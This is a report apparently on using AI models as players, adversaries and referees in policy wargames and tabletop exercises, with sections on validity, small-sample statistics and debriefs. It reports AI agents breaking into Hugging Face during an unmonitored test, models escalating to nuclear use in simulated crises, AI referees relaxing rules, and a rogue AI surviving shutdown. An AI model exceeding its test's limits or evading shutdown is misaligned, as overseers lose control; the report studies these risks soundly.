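Hogan and Brennen tried Snow Globe on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws an AI incident and then injects at random. In their sample run, a company's chess robot had broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger. A single AI player, representing the whole management, promised an apology, help with medical care, an investigation and a recall if the robot proved faulty. In the inject that followed, employees were furious because most had learned of the accident online or from outsiders, and the AI promised staff forums, press releases and training. The simulation took less than a minute, while a full game takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more.

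The AI's answers are sensible but include no trade-offs. They leave out whether an apology admits liability and who in the company can order a recall. An organiser could use such a run to check that a scenario makes sense before inviting people, but would learn little from it about how managers behave when they disagree.

In another test, AI players led two invented nuclear-armed countries that wanted the same province. Doves had instructions to avoid war at all costs, and hawks had instructions to pursue their goals even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks. The result mostly confirms that the model followed its instructions.

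*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan et al., December 2025) describes a game that the CIA and IQT ran in April 2025. Snow Globe can supply adversaries, but in this game it provided AI assistants to six human players. The players chose among personas such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician, which responded in distinct ways. In an earlier trial with a smaller model, personas tailored to individual players all behaved much alike, and the model often favoured negotiation when its persona called for something else.

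Players used the assistants for tasks such as understanding the scenario, comparing options and drafting recommendations. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. Everyone who responded thought their assistant seemed accurate, although the countries in the scenario were fictional and players had little to check the answers against. Only one player, the most experienced at writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

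### An AI Russia against NATO officers

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025 to test whether an AI could credibly play a hostile state. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway controls the resources. The officers had half an hour in each of five turns to choose a response by majority.

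The AI was prompted to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its main institutions, then produce one national decision per turn. The prompt also penalised options that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves only for obvious errors.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. It also staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public. The attachés and outside experts recognised the mixture of ambiguity and pressure short of war as typically Russian.

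The AI looked restrained partly because its prompt penalized escalation, which would have the same effect on almost any adversary. The disagreement among the officers is better evidence that the AI was a useful opponent. But a human playing Russia might have divided them just as much, and the institute did not run the exercise with one for comparison.

The experts' main complaint was that the AI was too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or used direct messages between leaders to intimidate, and it increased the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. The prompt gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight but didn't describe his appetite for risk or fear of humiliation. The AI mostly explained what a move accomplished, not why it had rejected the alternatives, so the players got little practice in reading an opponent's intentions. Wolfe suggests fixing the AI's objective at the start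 and making it list the options it turned down.

It also made factual errors. It claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Attachés can catch mistakes like these, but students might miss them and spend a whole turn negotiating over nonexistent gas shipments.

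### How models compare with people

The largest comparison with experts used models that are now several generations old. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the U.S. president in a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

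All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But after a de-escalatory first move, 65% of human teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73% to 86% of simulated teams. With only 48 human teams, the gap between 65% and 73% could easily be due to chance.

The models were much worse at imitating a team's discussion. Simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. Snow Globe's doves and hawks did behave differently, perhaps because their personas specified what to do about war, while the model has to infer this from a label such as "pacifist".

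*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with American graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both groups chose harsher actions in the second round, and Mistral's model had the clearest shift.

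The second-round agreement is even weaker than it looks, because each menu had three to six options and choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because the students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again. The models apparently made their second choices without knowing those results, since under the published prompt they gave their choices for both rounds in one answer. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first quite often.

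Other experiments have no human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known one from 2024, in which all five models tested escalated early in a simulated 14-day crisis. A 2025 follow-up with twelve later models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to give way or withdraw in any game.

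Those figures are alarming, but they don't show that models are more warlike than people in the same game. Payne's games had winners, and people also do things to win a game that they would never do in office. The details of the scenario also affected the results. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third with one, while GPT-5.2's wins rose from none to three-quarters. At George Mason, the AI playing Russia faced a penalty for escalation and never threatened to use a nuclear weapon. An organiser can get a reckless or a cautious opponent, depending on the model and the prompt.

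### AI referees

*Thumb on the scale* tested AI referees on 378 scripted actions from nine games about the Hugging Face break-in. Players state their odds of success, and the rulebook turns the odds into a target on a 20-sided die. A 60% chance requires a roll of at least 9, after a bonus or penalty for the arguments on each side. The experiment kept every roll the same and changed only the ruling. One action with a roll of 10 succeeded under the rulebook, which set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll. The same action failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to choose its own target, set it at 12 and gave no bonus.

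The referee's freedom affected the consistency of outcomes more than the choice of model did. When the model could only adjust the rulebook's numbers, running it a second time changed 3% of outcomes for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 6% for Gemini. When it set the target itself, rerunning it changed 16% and 14%. Switching models changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm a difference that small.

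An organiser could easily miss these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Whether a finding holds when the referee changes depends partly on how many rulings support it. The finding that a new generation of AI agents continues its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared. The adoption of a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings, and only one rerun changed it, in a single game. After-action reports should state how many rulings support each main finding, whether the referee is a model or a person. No people ruled on the same actions, so the experiment measures how consistent the AI referees were, not whether they were right.

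Players can also persuade an AI referee to relax the rules. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees in a role-playing game. On average, the models let players skip about 9% of the dice rolls that the rules required. They were most lenient when players gave a reason that sounded logical but was irrelevant, and newer models were not reliably stricter. The equivalent in an AI policy exercise would be a player who argues fluently that a regulator is bound to agree.

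Nobody knows how readily human players accept an AI referee's rulings, since *Thumb on the scale* used scripted players. The Snow Globe players mostly accepted their assistants' answers without checking them, which is a reason for concern. A referee that writes a polished explanation of why a treaty collapsed may discourage people from asking how likely the collapse was.

The U.S. Army War College gives the model less control over the outcome. According to War Room, instructors decide the main results of a simulated war over Taiwan, and a model then drafts the timeline, intelligence report and estimated losses. Instructors had to correct made-up details and adjust outcomes to suit the lesson. Security was harder to solve because the government's AI tool kept freezing. Staff moved to commercial chatbots, often on their own subscriptions, and worried that the material could reveal patterns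 in American military thinking.

### More runs, fewer people

Software can play hundreds of short games in a day, far more than the Intelligence Rising team ran in almost four years. An organiser can therefore change one assumption at a time and see which changes affect the ending. This is an easy way to choose the focus of a session with real officials, since few such sessions are possible.

The runs are much less informative about people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models resemble people on average but become more predictable as they become more capable. A long series of games played by one model can therefore look like strong evidence about human behaviour when it mostly repeats that model's habits.

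Small changes to the prompt can also affect results more than the policy being tested. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played a game about who controls Greenland. Wording that drew attention to coercion raised the share of escalatory moves from 10.7% to 28.6%, and a reminder of the most basic rules of international law brought it back to 10.9%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Organisers should word each prompt in several ways and distrust any result that appears with only one wording.

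AI governance exercises add a conflict of interest. If an OpenAI model plays OpenAI's chief executive, or decides whether a regulator catches the company hiding something, it may portray the company as more responsible than it is. *Thumb on the scale* cites research showing that AI judges favour text they wrote themselves, but it did not test whether they favour their developer. A rival's model may not be neutral either, and in that paper's experiment, models from Anthropic and Google judged the actions of a lab in OpenAI's position. Organisers could give the same decision to models from several developers, once with the company's real name and once with an invented one, and compare the answers.

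The evidence best supports using AI models to draft injects and background reports, because a person can correct the text before it affects play. A model can also play an adversary when the aim is to put the players under pressure and people who know the real adversary are in the room. As a referee, it should apply written rules and leave the rulings that decide the game to a person. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with emergency planners, presents fully automated simulations as a complement to existing tools such as tabletop exercises. One participant complained that tabletop exercises deal with "a kind of blank human". A model can give that imagined resident a family and a reason to ignore an evacuation order, but planners still have to find out whether real residents would behave that way.

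## Judging whether behaviour in an exercise matches real decisions

When a language model plays a minister, the organiser has to ask whether a real minister would act the same way. Human players raise the same question, because fifteen officials playing a cabinet for two hours may not act as a real cabinet would. How much validity an exercise needs, meaning how closely it must match the real situation, depends on what the organiser wants to claim from it.

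### Could happen, tends to happen, will happen

A single run can support the most modest claim, that something could happen, if credible players took the important steps themselves and no ruling or prepared inject forced the result. In one game of Intelligence Rising, American players spent six fictional years negotiating a treaty and then let a company break it, which shows that people who want a treaty can undermine it. But players' choices are evidence only about the human steps. Engineers would have to judge whether AI agents could take over factories, as they do in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario.

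To claim that something tends to happen, an organiser needs many runs with different players, and a comparison that shows what made the difference. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used 580 players to study whether uncertainty about cyberattacks makes nuclear war more likely. Their games suggested that leaders who fear for their command systems have no immediate incentive to strike first, contrary to one theory. A single session could not have counted against that theory, because one calm group might have been unusual.

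Using exercises to predict what will happen requires a track record. Building one means writing down predictions from a series of exercises, waiting to see what happens, and comparing the predictions' accuracy with that of a cheaper method. The AI exercises described so far have no such record.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for studying rare events that leave little other evidence. They advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, finds this too modest, because a game that correctly identifies what causes a behaviour should also improve estimates of how likely it is. Tecott is right about games that researchers repeat under controlled conditions, but most AI exercises are exploratory, and their organisers can seldom honestly claim more than that a behaviour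 could happen.

### Role-play against expert judgment

The best evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from disputes unrelated to AI. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. University students read a role, then a description of the dispute, and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Other students read the material and picked the most likely decision from a list. Green also emailed the material to 558 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 sent predictions.

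The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and students judging alone were right 28% of the time, about the same as picking at random. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one conflict and added three. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the resulting eight.

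| Conflict | Picking at random | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
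| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-playing predicted the real decision more accurately than game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, role-playing would do better in all eight by chance only once in 256 times. The most common decision among the groups that played each conflict matched the real one in seven of the eight. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had typically guessed that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%.

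Role-play can also show that a bad outcome is worth preparing for even when it isn't the most likely one. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher. People using unaided judgment put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12%. The role-plays ended in cancellation 42% of the time, and the real negotiation ended that way too.

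Critics objected to the choice of conflicts, since game theory may suit some disputes better than others. Green chose the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had written about. On those three, the game theorists improved to 39%, but role-players scored 63%. Green also found that role-play reduced errors by about as much in the conflicts that game theorists found easy as in those they found hard.

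That check covers only one kind of bias. All eight disputes were over, well documented, and simple enough for a few students to act out in about an hour, so the researchers may have unintentionally picked disputes that suit role-play. For six of the eight, the list of possible decisions was also written after the real decision was known.

The research was not very independent either. Armstrong, a long-standing advocate of role-play, had supplied four of Green's first six conflicts and much of the data on them. Armstrong also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if he answered the reviewers' concerns reasonably. It was Armstrong, too, who suggested dropping the conflict in which a drug company's board decides what to do about one of its products, because only one side was present and role-play is meant to simulate an interaction. The reason is fair, but this was also the only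 conflict in which role-players did worse, scoring 76% against the game theorists' 84%.

The drug company case is relevant to crisis exercises because a cabinet responding to a prepared crisis also has no opponent in the room. Role-players in that case still did much better than people judging alone, who scored 34%. A strategy game is closer to what Green tested. Organisers cannot apply the 62% figure to either format, because Green's students worked from an accurate description of a real dispute, while players in an AI exercise work from a situation the designers invented.

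### Students and senior officials

Nuclear wargames suggest that students are not adequate substitutes for officials, although Green's results might suggest that they are. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the declassified records of 26 American games played between 1958 and 1972, many with senior officials. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that these players were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

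The two findings are compatible. Most students have argued about money or fairness, so they can draw on experience when they play a nurse or a manager, but none has been responsible for nuclear forces. Students are therefore reasonable stand-ins when a decision depends on ordinary bargaining, but poor ones when it depends on what people learn to fear during a career in government. AI exercises contain both kinds of decision. Students might predict quite well how two companies will negotiate a shared safety standard, but they are less likely to know how a minister will react to a request to switch off part of the power grid.

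The records of Pauly's games also contain the players' reasons. Players mentioned the danger of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of any military need for nuclear weapons in nine, damage to reputation in eight and ethics in only three. Ludvik thinks that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications are debatable, and that readers need to know more about the scenarios. One scenario appears only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, the players' decision not to use nuclear weapons is unsurprising.

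A group's restraint is informative only if the scenario gave it a serious reason to act. If ministers in an AI exercise decline to restrict a model that has done little harm so far, they have not shown that they would leave a dangerous one alone.

### Players who have nothing to lose

Players who start a war or bankrupt a company in an exercise don't face the real consequences. Tecott doubts that people in a game would think as they would if their choices could destroy cities. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, agrees that no simulation can reproduce the pressure of such choices, but thinks it can let civilian leaders experience some of it.

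Roles and colleagues influence people even when nothing else is at stake. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which Green describes, participants read identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Those told they would represent the complainant gave different figures from those told they would represent the defendant, so the assignment alone had changed how they read the evidence. Colleagues also influence players, because an official who proposes something reckless in an exercise has to work with the others the next day.

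Exercises may also evoke the emotions of real decisions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two kinds of nuclear game at RAND in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while the social scientists held back in theirs, which was much more realistic and engaged the players' feelings. The players also differed, so realism may not be the whole explanation. Two groups in the same building studied the same weapons and reached opposite results, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a single design team.

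These pressures make an exercise more serious, but they differ from those a real decision-maker faces. The OpenAI executives who heard warnings about test security had release dates to meet. Someone playing an executive loses no revenue by missing a date, and may win everyone's approval by being careful.

Players don't face the real consequences of their decisions, so organisers can ask how those consequences would have changed what the players did. A player loses nothing by pausing a model, so a group that pauses readily is weak evidence of what a company would do. A group that refuses to pause is better evidence, because a real company would have even more reason to refuse. The teams in Intelligence Rising that turned down an offer to delay are an example, although they also wanted to win the game, a motive with no exact equivalent in a boardroom.

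### SIGMA II-64

Two American wargames are often used to show that exercises can be right and that organisers can spoil them. In the late summer of 1964, months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, senior officials met at the Pentagon to play out what would happen if it did. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, does not name the game, but the date fits SIGMA II-64, one of a series the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran from 1962 to 1967.

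General Earle Wheeler, one of the most senior US officers, led the team playing North Vietnam. When the Americans bombed, Wheeler's team sent more troops into the South. When the game ended, the bombing was still going on and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

The United States then adopted much the same policy, which makes this an unusually fair test. Usually a government that believes a warning changes course, and nobody learns whether the warning was right. In *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam*, Biles examined the US government's own studies of the bombing from 1965 to 1968 and found that it had achieved one of its five main goals, which was to make North Vietnam suffer heavily for the war. The bombing did not stop supplies reaching the South, break the North Vietnamese government's will or force it to negotiate, and it raised American and South Vietnamese morale only briefly.

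The Hoover Institution adds that the SIGMA games correctly gave the dates on which the bombing would start and Marines would land at Da Nang, and indicated that the war might need 500,000 American troops. The dates are the weakest evidence, because every scenario needs dates and some will turn out close. The forecast that Hanoi would respond to bombing by sending troops is better evidence, because it came with a reason that people could check at the time. RAND researchers who interviewed nearly 150 captured fighters and defectors also concluded that the enemy was highly motivated.

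Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found the same warning throughout the series of Vietnam wargames, despite changes in scenario, rules and players. General Curtis LeMay and other powerful participants were unconvinced, complaining that the games gave too little weight to air power. The organisers could have tested that complaint by doubling the damage from bombing and playing again. If Hanoi's team still held out, the objection would have been much weaker.

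One accurate series doesn't show how often wargames are accurate. People still discuss the SIGMA games because the Vietnam War went so badly, and nobody has counted the Pentagon games that warned of disasters that never came. Schneider told an audience at Hoover that accuracy is the wrong way to judge a game.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the U.S. military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping. His forces struck first, using missiles and small boats, and sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

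The organisers refloated the ships and started again. They also told Van Riper's side to switch on radars that the Americans could destroy, and not to fire on certain troop-carrying aircraft. Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest. The Americans won, and the military's own report later acknowledged that the limits on the opposing side had ended up scripting the result.

Restarting the exercise was defensible. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise, and General Peter Pace pointed out that a force killed on the first day would otherwise learn nothing for the next thirteen. The mistake was to treat the restarted exercise as a test, because although it could still train people, an American victory was no longer evidence that the new methods worked. The first attack remains evidence that a fleet could be surprised in this way, although people still argue about how realistically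 the computers modelled it.

AI exercises have milder versions of this problem. Suppose players cut the power to every data centre that a rogue AI is using, and the facilitator then says that copies survived elsewhere, because the players need an opponent for turn two. The session can continue, and may be more useful as a result, but the after-action report should not conclude that shutdowns fail. It should list every restart, every move that the facilitator blocked, and what would have happened without these interventions.

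### What four runs out of four can show

Smith and colleagues report several reactions that appeared in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, such as arguing about who was responsible. Four runs are too few to show that nearly every group would react that way. A reaction that only half of all groups have would still appear in all four runs about 6% of the time.

If a proportion *p* of all possible groups would show the behaviour, the chance that four independent groups all show it is *p*⁴. This chance equals 0.05 when *p* is 0.47, so if the true rate were below 47%, all four groups would show the behaviour less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 47% the lower limit at 95% one-sided confidence. The three European exercises about FlowGPT leave a wider range of possible rates, with a lower limit of 37%, because the cube root of 0.05 is 0.37.

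| Result | Lowest true rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 3 runs out of 3 | 37% |
| 3 runs out of 4 | 25% |
| 4 runs out of 4 | 47% |
| 10 runs out of 10 | 74% |
| 14 runs out of 14 | 81% |

What groups fail to do in an exercise is just as hard to interpret. If none of four groups thinks of calling the company's engineers, up to 53% of all groups might still think of it.

Even these limits are too high, because the calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Smith and colleagues recruited some players by recommendation, and people who recommend one another often share opinions. Four such groups may therefore provide only as much information as two unrelated ones, which would lower the limit from 47% to 22%. If the groups were similar enough to count as one, the limit would be 5%.

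Runs that share the same designers have a different problem, which more runs cannot solve. The Robot Insurgency materials prompted the argument about blame. If that argument came up in 100 runs out of 100, the lower limit would be 97%, but this would only describe how people respond to RAND's question. A real cabinet might spend its first hour on something else. To find out, another team would have to write a scenario about a similar attack without seeing RAND's version.

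The calculation estimates only how often groups like these would react this way to this scenario. Inferring from that how a government would behave in a real crisis requires evidence such as Green's.

### The exercises and July 2026

RAND published the results of Robot Insurgency in 2025 and the results of the European exercises on 1 July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, so neither team could have adjusted its findings to fit the incident.

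| What the exercises stressed | What happened | How well it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell who is behind an AI-enabled attack | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible | Well. A rogue AI was also among the suspects in Robot Insurgency |
| Officials need to tell an accident from a deliberate attack | Hugging Face reported a crime, and the cause was a test that had gone wrong | Well |
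| The government depends on what the developer chooses to reveal | OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, and it set the limits of the outside investigation | Well, though OpenAI did come forward |
| Nobody has agreed when an incident becomes a national crisis | State reporting laws had thresholds, but they were too high to apply. OpenAI had no clear rule for stopping a test | Partly |
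| Countries need backup infrastructure and a back channel to China | Nobody needed either | Not tested |

The exercises largely missed the source of the danger. The European scenario was about criminals misusing a released model, and Robot Insurgency began after an attack had spread across the country. In July, the important decisions were made earlier and inside one company, which had to decide whether to keep a test running and how closely to watch it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system on which it tested models. The ministers in the two exercises could have done little about that during the crisis.

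The partial match on thresholds is also weaker than it looks. The European officials lacked a threshold because nobody had agreed one, whereas New York's legislators had. Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's AI safety law, said that the version they passed would have required OpenAI to report the incident, but that the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Bores has an interest in defending the original bill, but if he is right, the gap resulted from a political fight, and an exercise without lobbyists would have been unlikely to reveal it.

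Three good matches are weaker support for the exercises than they seem, because there were many chances for a match. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, and Shamir and colleagues list another thirteen issues and priorities. Some of these 32 items overlap, but if each had only a one in ten chance of resembling any given AI incident, about three would match by luck.

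Some of the matches were also easy to predict without an exercise. RAND's 1995 cyberattack games had already shown that attacks are hard to tell from accidents. Suppose a valid exercise would certainly have raised this problem, and a worthless one would have had a 90% chance of raising it because every expert already knew about it. Someone who had thought the exercise equally likely to be valid or worthless should then raise their probability that it was valid from 50% to about 53%. The exercise deserves more credit for the match on dependence on the developer, since the FlowGPT scenario spelled out how a company's interests could distort the government's understanding of the situation, although the designers had written that dependence into the scenario themselves.

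A better test would have to start before the next incident. The organisers could write down five predictions that could prove wrong, such as "the developer will know about the incident for at least three days before any government does", and ask somebody outside the project to score them. They should also use a comparison group like Green's, in which a dozen people similar to the players read the scenario alone, without role-play, and list the problems they expect. If their list matches later events as often as the players' list does, the role-play added nothing to the forecast, though the exercise may still have been good training.

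## Debriefing participants and following up findings

An exercise can be worth running even if it forecasts nothing, as long as players learn from it and somebody fixes what went wrong. Both depend on what happens after the exercise ends. The order below suits a debrief of about 45 minutes.

1. **Leave the role (5 minutes).** The facilitator announces that play is over. Players give their own names and jobs, and mention one thing their character did that they would not do. They can then criticise the minister's decision without criticising the colleague who played the minister. In a rehearsal, where people play themselves, the facilitator instead checks that no practice notice is on its way to a real regulator.
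2. **Rebuild the sequence of decisions (10 minutes).** The note-taker puts the log on a screen and the players correct it. They settle who decided what, and when, before anyone explains why. Otherwise people defend decisions that they remember in the wrong order.
3. **Ask what each person knew and feared (10 minutes).** For the two or three decisions that mattered most, everyone writes an answer, and the most junior person reads first. Asking about fear helps explain silences. An engineer may have suspected a break-in but worried about stopping an approved test.
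4. **Separate the game from the institution (10 minutes).** Would the problem have arisen with another facilitator or other rules? When a player in Intelligence Rising misunderstood secret actions, that was a fault in the game. A contact list that names someone who has left is a fault in the company. If nobody in the room can tell, someone agrees to find out.
5. **Name one change, with an owner and a date (10 minutes).** The owner must have the power to make the change. Other findings go into the after-action report, but one change that people carry out is worth more than twenty that they admire.

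*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review by Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), recommends including people who can carry out improvements. It also describes a second debrief a few weeks later, once participants have had time to think. That debrief is a good time to ask the owner what has happened so far.

### From a complaint to a tested change

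Suppose the invented rehearsal above, in which an AI company was slow to pause its model, took place on 4 May. The company could record the main finding like this.

| Part of the entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| First version | "We did not know who could pause the model." |
| What happened | The head of safety was on a flight. The engineer on call had no authority, and 63 minutes passed before anyone telephoned the chief executive. |
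| Game or institution? | Institution. Any absence would have had the same effect, because the real playbook names no deputy. |
| Change | If neither executive answers within ten minutes, the engineer on call may pause the customer version for up to four hours. |
| Owner and date | The chief operating officer, who controls both the playbook and access to the control system, by 1 June. |
| Cost | Two days of engineering work, and a list from sales of customers, such as hospitals, that need a fallback. |
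| Test | A different engineer, an unannounced hour and two executives who don't answer. The pause must take effect within 45 minutes of the first call. In May it took 99. |
| Result, 15 June | Failed, at 80 minutes. The engineer had the authority, but the control system rejected his login. |
| Result, 29 June | Passed, at 41 minutes. |

If the company had closed the entry when it rewrote the playbook, it would have recorded a success even though its engineers still could not stop the model.

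### How well debriefs work

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples of people and teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves instead of a manager telling them what they did wrong. The session also had to aim to improve performance rather than judge it, discuss specific events, and use more than one source of information.

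On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical team that debriefed would do better than about 75% of teams that didn't. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which matches a rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th and doesn't necessarily mean 25% fewer mistakes. Without three unusually large results, the average falls to 0.54, which puts the typical team ahead of about 71%.

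The same three results affect the advice on how to run a debrief. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Type of debrief | All samples | Without the three largest results |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the team, with team performance measured | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| Aimed at the team, with individual performance measured | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
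| With a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| Highly structured | 0.69 (13) | 0.56 (11) |
| Moderately structured | 0.54 (18) | 0.54 (18) |
| With video or similar aids | 0.66 (33) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without such aids | 0.62 (6) | 0.62 (6) |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli conclude that a debrief works best when its participants, aim and measure of success are all at the same level, either team or individual. Removing the outliers doesn't change the direction of that result, but it eliminates most of the advantage for teams. Facilitators probably help, though only two small samples had no facilitator. Longer debriefs were not measurably better, and the average lasted 18 minutes, so a group short of time can shorten every step above and keep the order.

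In 2021 Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur pooled 61 studies and found a larger average effect, 0.79, on a wider range of training results. They agreed with the earlier analysis about matching the debrief to the team or the individual but, unlike it, found that objective records of performance, such as video, consistently helped. This is a reason to keep a timed log of an AI exercise, which takes little effort. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates both analyses as middling in quality. Results in the first varied widely between studies of uneven design, and checks in the second for missing unfavourable studies gave mixed results.

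These averages apply better to some exercises than to others. Most of the 46 samples came from simulations, more than half were medical, and the teams had about five members, who typically debriefed around three times. A medical team can apply what it learned in the next simulated emergency, but fifteen officials who have played a cabinet once may never do so again. The research is a better guide for engineers who rehearse a pause every few months than for ministers. It also measured how well participants performed, not whether their employers made changes such as updating a contact list.

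### Two exercises that came before disasters

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent eight days on an exercise about a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a U.S. Senate committee's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, explains that planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write the plan. A contractor produced a 120-page draft in August 2004, and Katrina struck on 29 August 2005.

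According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation held in Britain in October 2016 of a flu pandemic that had infected up to half the population. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then turned the findings into a programme of work.

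| Exercise | What the exercise or its follow-up called for | What had happened when the real emergency came |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before the storm | No level of government had arranged them |
| Hurricane Pam | Rescuers take people to high ground, and others move them on to medical centres | Crews rescued thousands, but many people waited on high ground for days without food or water |
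| Hurricane Pam | A way to evacuate flooded hospitals and nursing homes | Planners had foreseen the problem but had no solution |
| Cygnus | Plans to expand health and social care in a crisis | Unfinished |
| Cygnus | Arrangements for a very large number of deaths | Officials had completed some of the work |
| Cygnus | Draft emergency legislation | Finished |
| Cygnus | An updated version of the 2011 flu pandemic strategy | Unfinished |

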